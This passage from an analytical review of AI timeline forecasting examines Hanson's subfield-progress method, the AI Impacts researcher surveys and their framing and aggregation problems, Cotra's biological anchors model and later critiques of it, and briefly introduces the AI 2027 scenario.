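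Taking the median subfield adds another assumption. If human-level AI needs every subfield in the first table, the wait depends on the slowest and is at least 3,980 years. If progress in language could supply most of the rest, the wait would be 80 years by Cardie's answer. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that the right choice depends on what "subfield" means. The median is reasonable for subfields such as vision and language, which are groups of tasks that a general system has to handle. It is less suitable for subfields built around a method, because one successful method can make the others obsolete, as neural networks have largely done to genetic algorithms. Hanson's list mixes both kinds. His rule about old definitions also keeps abandoned methods in the sample, and *AGI Timelines* predicts that many subfields will be dead ends.

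### Objections and Hanson's replies

Hanson relied on the estimate in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of emulated human brains. He expected such emulations within roughly a century, so his scenario required AI built by ordinary methods to take longer. In *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had used informal conversations instead of published surveys of hundreds of researchers. Alexander also objected that Hanson had held brain emulation to a lower standard, since as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when it would be possible.

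Hanson's fullest answer to the point about surveys is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019). He accepted that researchers asked for a date tend to say 40 or 50 years, but doubted those answers because researchers give much later dates when asked about people losing their jobs. He attributes the difference to abstract versus detailed thinking. People asked about "AI in general" tend to use a simple theory that leaves out the difficulties, whereas someone who has spent 20 years on one set of problems and is asked how far they have come will remember the obstacles that remain. Experience also helps in judging new results. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a champion, newcomers might have thought that human-level AI was close, but an experienced researcher could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real tasks.

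This is a good reason to trust such people about the past, but the extrapolation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hanson conceded that past experience is relevant only if the field is still in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

Alexander's second objection is that a larger economy, better technology and more money for AI research should make future progress faster than past progress. In his book, Hanson replied that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research, which he thought was weak support for a claim about AI. *AGI Timelines* notes that Hanson elsewhere cites a broader study of research spending in 30 countries, but still gives him only about a 15%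 chance of being basically right about the timing.

The difficulty remains even with diminishing returns, because the past pace already depended on growing inputs. Suppose that the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold during the 20 years in which a field covered 5% of the distance. Covering the remaining 95% at the same pace would take 380 years and require 19 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷, which is physically implausible. If the growth stopped earlier, the past pace would no longer apply. The extrapolation can hold over centuries only if progress depends on something other than these inputs.

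Hanson's deeper reason for expecting a steady pace is that innovation consists mostly of small improvements. If a single discovery could complete the work at any time, an average wait of 200 years would mean a chance of about 1 in 200 every year. If the work consists of thousands of small steps, the total time varies much less and finishing early is unlikely. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Hanson treats the distance to human-level AI as grind, or as so many small insights that they average out. Critics who expect a few large discoveries can accept his 5–10% estimate and still reject his forecast of centuries.

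Hanson does not take the formula's output literally. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after the language model GPT-3 appeared, he gave a median date of roughly 2150, more than two centuries before AI Impacts' 2392. He recalled leaving graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that human-level AI was near, and concluded that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", a caution that also applies to the percentages his respondents gave.

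### The subfields in 2026

Nobody can check a forecast for 2392 yet, but its assumption of a constant pace implies how far each subfield should have come by now. Cardie's answer implies that natural language processing is about 33% of the way to human level in 2026, and Kautz's implies 15%. Both figures look far too low. Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that machine translation had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Language models have since written competent essays and passed the bar exam. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models now complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day. Software engineering was not on Hanson's list, but it draws on question answering and reasoning, which his respondents thought were far off.

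Robotics has progressed less. Dollar's answer implies that robotic grasping has still covered under 2% of the distance, or somewhat more with the acceleration he had noticed. Robots remain clumsier than people with unfamiliar objects, so a slow pace is more plausible there, though no agreed measure could distinguish 2% from 20%. Other answers are harder to compare with the present. Timothy Meese, who gave 5%, studies early vision in humans, so his figure may describe how well scientists understand human sight more than how well machines see.

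Knowledge representation shows how a subfield can matter less than its researchers expected. In the 1990s, much of the work went into designing explicit ways to store facts and rules. Language models instead learn from large amounts of text, and they can answer many questions without anyone having encoded the facts explicitly. Shanahan's 10% may have been a fair judgement of the subfield as researchers saw it in 1992, but later systems did not need to cover much of the remaining distance.

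## Surveys of AI researchers: time bands, years and probabilities

Researchers can also estimate an arrival date directly, without considering how far their field has come. In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. They could answer 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Very few chose 5 or 10 years, and the rest split fairly evenly among the other three answers.

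Michie's time bands lost much of the detail his respondents could have given. A respondent who expected the machine in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, and one who was certain of 50 years gave the same answer as one who thought it only slightly more likely than 20. The 20-year answers were proved wrong in 1992 and the 50-year answers in 2022. The people who chose "more than 50 years" were right, but that answer covers both 51 years and 500. Later surveys collected numbers with probabilities attached, which keeps more of each person's opinion but requires analysts to make more decisions about how to combine the answers.

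### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts has run the largest of these surveys four times since 2016, with nearly identical questions. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents leave out tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

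The latest wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the 50% dates from all four waves.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
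| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also gives 2059 for the second wave, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves, gives 2060.

The expected date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in a single year that included the launch of ChatGPT. A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain the jump. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and six conferences and journals in 2023, but the researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. Respondents revised their forecasts much less for narrower tasks, whose remaining steps are clearer. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

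In every wave, fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who worry little about AI may not have opened the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about timelines, since people optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to take part. Grace and her co-authors compared response rates across groups in 2023 and found that most were similar, but they could only check characteristics they knew for the people who did not reply. Opinions differ between groups; in the first three waves, for example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

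The 2024 sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If those employees expect HLMI sooner than academics do, including more of them would give a date earlier than 2042. The answers were also 21 months old when published.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of two versions of its questions about dates, and the respondent gets that version throughout. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each answer in either version gives three points on a forecast curve, which shows the probability of arrival by each year, so the two versions should agree.

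They don't. The economist and programmer Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023.

| Probability given, years asked for | Median answer | Years given, probability asked for | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance at 20 years, while those asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The second group's date for a 10% chance was also twice as far away as the first group's. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with 50% dates 17 and 34 years away. They had assigned the question versions at random, so the wording must have caused the difference.

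The effect was just as clear for a specific occupation. Respondents who were asked about 2043 gave a median 50% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by then. But among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities version makes respondents name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely, which suggests that it will arrive eventually. Someone who doubts this can name a year thousands of years away, but people rarely think that far ahead. In the fixed-years version, the same person can write 0% for all three years. The choice of years may also influence the answers, much as the scale on a deck of cards influenced the estimates in Tamrakar and Jørgensen's experiment. Neither explanation shows which version is more accurate. AI Impacts combines both, so its published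 date is a compromise between two groups whose answers differ by a factor of two.

Even allowing for the framing effect, forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2023. The longer of the two 2023 forecasts was 34 years, compared with the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about a second milestone, the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines working without help can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In every wave of the survey, researchers have put FAOL decades later than HLMI. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

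| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap also appears in the raw answers. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities version, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what respondents thought the decades in between would look like. Taken literally, their dates imply that machines will be able to do every task better than people, including AI research, for two generations before they can do every job.

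Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That instruction could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. In 2023 the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the instruction were the only difference, respondents would have to believe that science had at most a 2 in 30 chance (about 7%) of continuing for those 20 years without major disruption. Few researchers can be that pessimistic, though the calculation is rough because the two medians come from different people.

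The order of the questions may matter more. Before they reached FAOL, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen. A person who has just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon or a priest is likely to have particular obstacles in mind. Hanson's distinction between abstract and detailed thinking predicts the same result, since a list of jobs is more detailed than "every task". Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility alone, and thought about how slowly employers and regulators would accept such machines. AI Impacts changed the definition, the instruction and the preceding questions together, so its data cannot separate their effects.

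The choice of question affects the date more than any revision between waves has, but people who cite the survey usually mention only one answer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and the seventh also gave the later date for FAOL.

### Drawing a curve through three answers

A group forecast for any year requires each person's probability for that year, but each person has supplied only three points. AI Impacts fills in the rest with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long right tail. Two numbers determine the curve, its shape and its scale, so it can pass exactly through two points but will usually miss a third.

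A gamma curve fits typical answers fairly well. If someone gives the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve that passes through the last two points reaches 10% after about 5.5 years instead of 5. But some people's answers are spaced so differently that a curve matching two of them misses the third badly. Adamczewski shows one such respondent, who gave a 90% chance of reaching the milestone within 150 years. Under the fitted curve, that chance was 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

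The way AI Impacts measured the fit made such cases worse. It chose the curve with the smallest squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, turning a 90% into nearly 100% costs no more than turning a 50% into 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which for a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q* is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

By this measure, the error at 90% in his example adds about 27 times as much to the loss as moving from 50% to 60%. The squared measure tends to produce curves that fit two answers very well and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor for this reason. Adamczewski also developed flexible curves that pass through all three answers.

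Neither improvement noticeably changed the group forecast. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little influence. The choice of curve matters little for the group's 50% date, but it matters more for studying how individual researchers think about very early or very late arrival, because the gamma curve distorts those answers.

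### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

The analyst then has to combine the curves, and can do so by averaging the probabilities people give for each year or by averaging the years in which their curves reach each probability. Suppose Ana thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and Ben thinks the same about the next 100.

| Forecast | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
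|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Ben | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Average of their probabilities | 3.3 | 16.7 | 80 |
| Average of their years | 6 | 30 | 54 |

After 20 years Ana's probability is 100% and Ben's is 20%, so the average is 60%. The average reaches 50% early because Ana's curve rises quickly, and takes a long time to reach 90% because all the remaining doubt is Ben's. Averaging the probabilities assumes that either Ana or Ben is right, with equal chances. Averaging the years instead gives an intermediate forecast, spread over 60 years, that neither of them holds.

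A third forecaster, Carla, spreads her forecast evenly over 1,000 years. Averaging the three people's years gives a 50% date 187 years away, while averaging their probabilities gives one about 45 years away. As with single estimates, the longest answer dominates an average of years. This made the method useless in the 2023 survey, where the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

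AI Impacts therefore averages probabilities. Adamczewski considered an alternative, the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies the odds from n forecasters, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. The advantage is that very small probabilities affect the result more. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1%.

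But a single answer of 0% makes the product zero, regardless of the other answers. A single 100% makes it infinite, and if both occur the result is undefined. At least half of the fixed-years respondents gave a 0% chance of FAOL within ten years. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds their values to 0 or 1. Analysts can replace extreme answers with, say, 1% and 99%, but the result then depends heavily on the limits they pick. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average of probabilities corresponds roughly to limits of 10% and 90%. He thought those limits were too severe, since half of the respondents had been asked about those very probabilities.

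He chose the median instead. It gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability, because every person's curve only rises. For Ana, Ben and Carla, it is Ben's curve, which reaches 50% after 50 years. The median again limits the influence of extreme answers, but it largely ignores minority views. If a quarter of researchers think FAOL will never happen, the average probability across all researchers can't exceed 75% in any year, while the median can approach 100%.

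### A single forecast for both milestones

Adamczewski also merged HLMI and FAOL, on the ground that they are two descriptions of the same event. He gave both questions equal weight, although more people had answered the one about HLMI. The table compares his result with the curves that the earlier method produces from the same 2023 survey. (His recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly before the published 2116.)

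| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast is harder to quote selectively than two separate ones, but its range is suspiciously narrow. Its 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and 792 for FAOL. It combines two groups whose 50% dates differ by more than 60 years, yet looks more certain than either, because the median discards most of the disagreement. Adamczewski himself has very low confidence that the median is better than an average of probabilities.

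He deals with the problem by also reporting the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of his curves range from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and for 2103 they range from 25% to 100%. Opinions about FAOL in 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so almost nobody's opinion is close to the central figure. The shaded band in AI Impacts' own graphs shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, though readers can easily mistake it for the spread of opinion. The band became narrower in 2023 only because more people replied.

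Some of that spread comes from the wording of the questions, because the curves combine answers to all the versions. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on the subject unstable or undefined, but he still thinks a merged figure is useful, and recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of the 50% date. That is sensible, although a planner concerned with the chance of early arrival would do better with the separate curves, because the one for HLMI reaches 20% 17 years earlier than the merged forecast.

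Other ways of asking do not settle the matter either. When Grace and colleagues asked the share-of-distance question in 2023, the median answer implied 19 more years, close to the forecast for HLMI but far from the one for FAOL.

### How the milestones of 2016 fared

Forecasts of HLMI and FAOL cannot be scored yet, but the 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, and the predicted dates for many of those have passed. Grace and colleagues reported that 20 of the 32 had a 50% date within ten years, by mid-2026. These 20 included translating text as well as a fluent amateur (2024) and writing a high-school history essay that would earn a good grade (2026).

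A fair score compares the number of milestones reached by a particular date with the sum of the probabilities that the forecasts gave for that date. Each of the 20 milestones had at least a 50% chance, so together they contribute at least 10 to the sum, and the other 12 add some more. The forecasts could therefore be well calibrated without all 20 arriving on time. Even a close match would be limited evidence of calibration, because a single improvement in language models could deliver translation, essays and simple programming together.

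The language milestones have been reached. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, more than three years before the 50% date, and current models translate, answer factual questions from the web and write simple programs. The 2016 respondents also expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but the 2023 respondents still placed that milestone in the future. Some researchers had therefore expected essays too late and laundry folding too early, and an overall count would hide both errors.

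Scorers could reasonably disagree about whether some milestones had been reached. One required a program to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft while watching a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's highest league, but it received game information through a special interface. AI Impacts also counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if none has chosen to, so the absence of a demonstration does not prove that such a forecast was wrong.

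Later surveys offer only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. By contrast, when Grace and her co-authors compared their 2022 and 2023 results with those of 2016 for 18 tasks, the forecasts for 15 had moved later. This suggests that the 2016 group was too optimistic, though part of the shift may be an artefact of the survey design. AI Impacts kept the old tasks on its list whether or not it thought AI had already achieved them, and asked how many years each would take from the date of the survey. If a task had been forecast for 2020 but achieved in 2019, a respondent in 2023 could not give the 2019 date, and any later answer would make the original forecast seem too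 early.

The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so the first part of their forecast can be scored soon. If HLMI has not arrived by 2027, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 1% would score 0.0002, and one of 20% would score 0.08. All three scores would look good, so they would be of little help in deciding which forecaster to believe about 2047.

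## Biological anchors: distance in orders of magnitude of computation

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sets out every step behind its forecast, which survey respondents need not do. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when to expect transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would have taken to train such a system in 2020, and then when somebody would be able to afford to train one. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she called that date a proxy and said that TAI would not necessarily arrive this way.

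Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra had to rely on her own judgement. She took several quantities from biology, the "anchors" of her title, and turned each into a probability distribution over amounts of computation. She then weighted each distribution by how plausible she found it.

### Six anchors and their weights

Three of the anchors start from the human brain, which Cotra thought performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 designs would need ten times as many. To get from running a model to training it, she used this formula:

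training computation = F × H × KP^α

Here *F* is the number of operations per second of activity at human speed. *H* is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds the model must work on an example before anyone can tell how well it did. The last term, the number of examples, depends on *P*, the model's number of parameters, and on *K* and α, which Cotra estimated from existing systems. With α at about 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

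The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run long projects might get none for years. At a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, each example requires about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so her median total of 3 × 10³⁴ operations implies about 10¹⁴ examples.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
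|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-based model, examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-based model, examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
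| Long horizon | Brain-based model, examples lasting up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10²¹ animals alive at any one time by 10⁴ operations per second per animal and by 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. The rate per animal is about what she assumed for a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she first got a median of 10²⁷ operations. She then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because a company would probably have trained a transformative model already if it were that cheap. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸.

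The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra combined the distributions by averaging their probabilities, as AI Impacts does with its respondents' curves. The midpoint of the mixture lies near the medium-horizon anchor. She gave a 10% probability to none of the anchors being large enough and assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case, so her forecast for 2100 could not exceed 90%.

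### From orders of magnitude to years

Three trends narrow the gap between the computation developers can afford and the computation they need. Chips get cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the computation required. The yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add up to a single rate in orders of magnitude per year. Dividing the gap, also in orders of magnitude, by this rate gives the number of years until it closes.

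| Gap | At 0.5 a year | At 1 a year | At 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 11 years | 7.3 years |

The pace therefore matters as much as the distance. Underestimating the computation required by a factor of ten misses one order of magnitude out of 11 and makes the forecast wait only about 9% too short, whereas assuming half the true pace makes it twice as long as it should be.

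Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which contributes 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and assumed that spending would double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly as it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. With these inputs, the chance that somebody could afford to train TAI was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median was 2050. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that every anchor reaches 50% by 2060 except evolution, which takes until about 2090. The curves then flatten because the model limits the total progress in algorithms and prices.

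Cotra spread the requirement over many orders of magnitude but used single values for the trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that her final dates therefore didn't reflect her uncertainty about the pace. If the pace is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude per year, the average pace of 1 would close a gap of ten orders of magnitude in 10 years, but the actual time will be either 20 years or 6.7. The same comment predicted slower hardware progress and later dates, which has held up less well than its point about uncertainty.

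### The same inputs in a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions) and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. A few of the questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their median answers with Cotra's figures. The first of Cotra's figures below comes from her 2022 update.

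| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The questions did not match exactly. Superforecasters predicted the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters also predicted progress in algorithms for image recognition, while Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress for TAI.

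Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's anchors. The chance of affordable TAI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090. Most of the difference came from the forecasts of spending and chip prices, which together narrow the gap to the required computation by 0.24 orders of magnitude a year in Cotra's forecast and 0.11 in the superforecasters'. The superforecasters predicted faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but this made up for little of the difference, probably because the model limits how far algorithms can improve.

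The superforecasters' answers on spending soon looked too low. By 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had estimated that the most expensive training run to date cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. Epoch's estimate of operations per dollar also fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Cotra's forecast of it was wrong too, but closer.

When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median chance of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas the model gave about 35% with their inputs. They may have rejected Cotra's anchors. But they also gave a 3% chance that the burst of economic growth that defined TAI in the tournament would happen by 2100, which is inconsistent with 3.75% by 2070.

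### Are computation and biology the right guide?

Computation is a useful proxy only if more of it reliably produces more capable systems. Cotra's own report describes how training might get stuck on poor solutions however long it runs, in which case even as much computation as all of evolution used would not be enough. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restates an assumption that chips will keep getting cheaper, since any finite requirement eventually becomes affordable. Scott Alexander replied in a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), that working out when the requirement becomes affordable is still useful, and that improvement since 2020 has come largely from building data centres. This supports the proxy for systems built so far, though not necessarily for more capable future ones.

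The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the anchors, arguing that estimates made without understanding how intelligence works will have no connection to the answer. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* develops this argument by comparing the report with ordinary rough estimation. If someone multiplies five quantities and gets each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one of the quantities has no bearing on the question, the result can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other such results does not help. The post's main example of an irrelevant quantity is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematodes.

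Alexander replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. But the forecast still depends on a single comparison with the brain and a guess about the horizon length. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. Epoch AI's later model, the Direct Approach, estimates the computation required from scaling laws (measured relationships between computation and performance) instead of biology. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median date as 2036. The model also used newer data on prices, spending and algorithms, so the earlier date doesn't show that the anchors were too high.

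Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that they did, by letting models compute for longer on each question to improve their answers. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations differed by a factor of about 100. Alexander accepts that this technique was important but considers its effect too small to matter over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the post put the gain at about two years of progress, which would explain only a small part of a two-decade error.

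A larger breakthrough that let machines learn as efficiently as people could cut the requirement from 10³⁴ operations to something near 10²⁴. By Cotra's estimate, a person's brain performs about that many operations between birth and the age of 32. Cotra's steady trend in algorithms doesn't account for a drop of ten orders of magnitude in one step, and the 5% weight on the lifetime anchor covers only discoveries that researchers could make within a few years of 2020.

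### Which parameter was wrong

Alexander's retrospective compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025, using a report card that John Crox compiled from Epoch's data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. According to the report card, the gain was 200% a year, so developers needed only a third of the previous year's computation to get the same result.

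With all the trends combined, Cotra's forecast implied that effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. The report card gives 10.7-fold, or 1.03 orders of magnitude. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which is about 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. That gap would close around 2041 at Cotra's pace and around 2031 at the faster pace. Her actual forecast was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow.

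Crox's own recalculation gave a similar answer. He used Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's data, Davidson's model gives 2030. Cotra's 2020 inputs gave less than a 10% chance of a date that early. She had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

Cotra said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined task more easily than they can improve a general ability. Alexander says later work found that measured progress varies tenfold between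 tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

| Estimate of progress in algorithms | Computation required halves every | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch, 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch's figure in Crox's report card, 2025 | 7.6 months | 3-fold |

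Even without her adjustment, the rate from Cotra's source would have been well below the recent estimates. Those estimates are uncertain too, because analysts infer them by comparing models that differ in both computation and algorithms. If the developers with the most computation also have the best algorithms, analysts will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to computation and underestimate progress in algorithms. If smaller developers have the better algorithms, analysts will overestimate that progress.

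Crox could score Cotra's trends after five years because prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms are observable, but nobody can score her anchors this way until someone trains a transformative model. Alexander judged her date to be about twenty years too late by comparing it with other people's current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

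## AI 2027: adding up the gaps to a superhuman coder

Researchers can already measure how well AI systems write software, though they cannot yet test Cotra's anchors. In 2025 a group of forecasters used such measurements to estimate when AI would take over the coding work at an AI company. Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over this work in 2027 and much more capable systems soon follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

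The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year, and they afterwards added a note saying their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because the forecasts have a long right tail. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. It suggests reading the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

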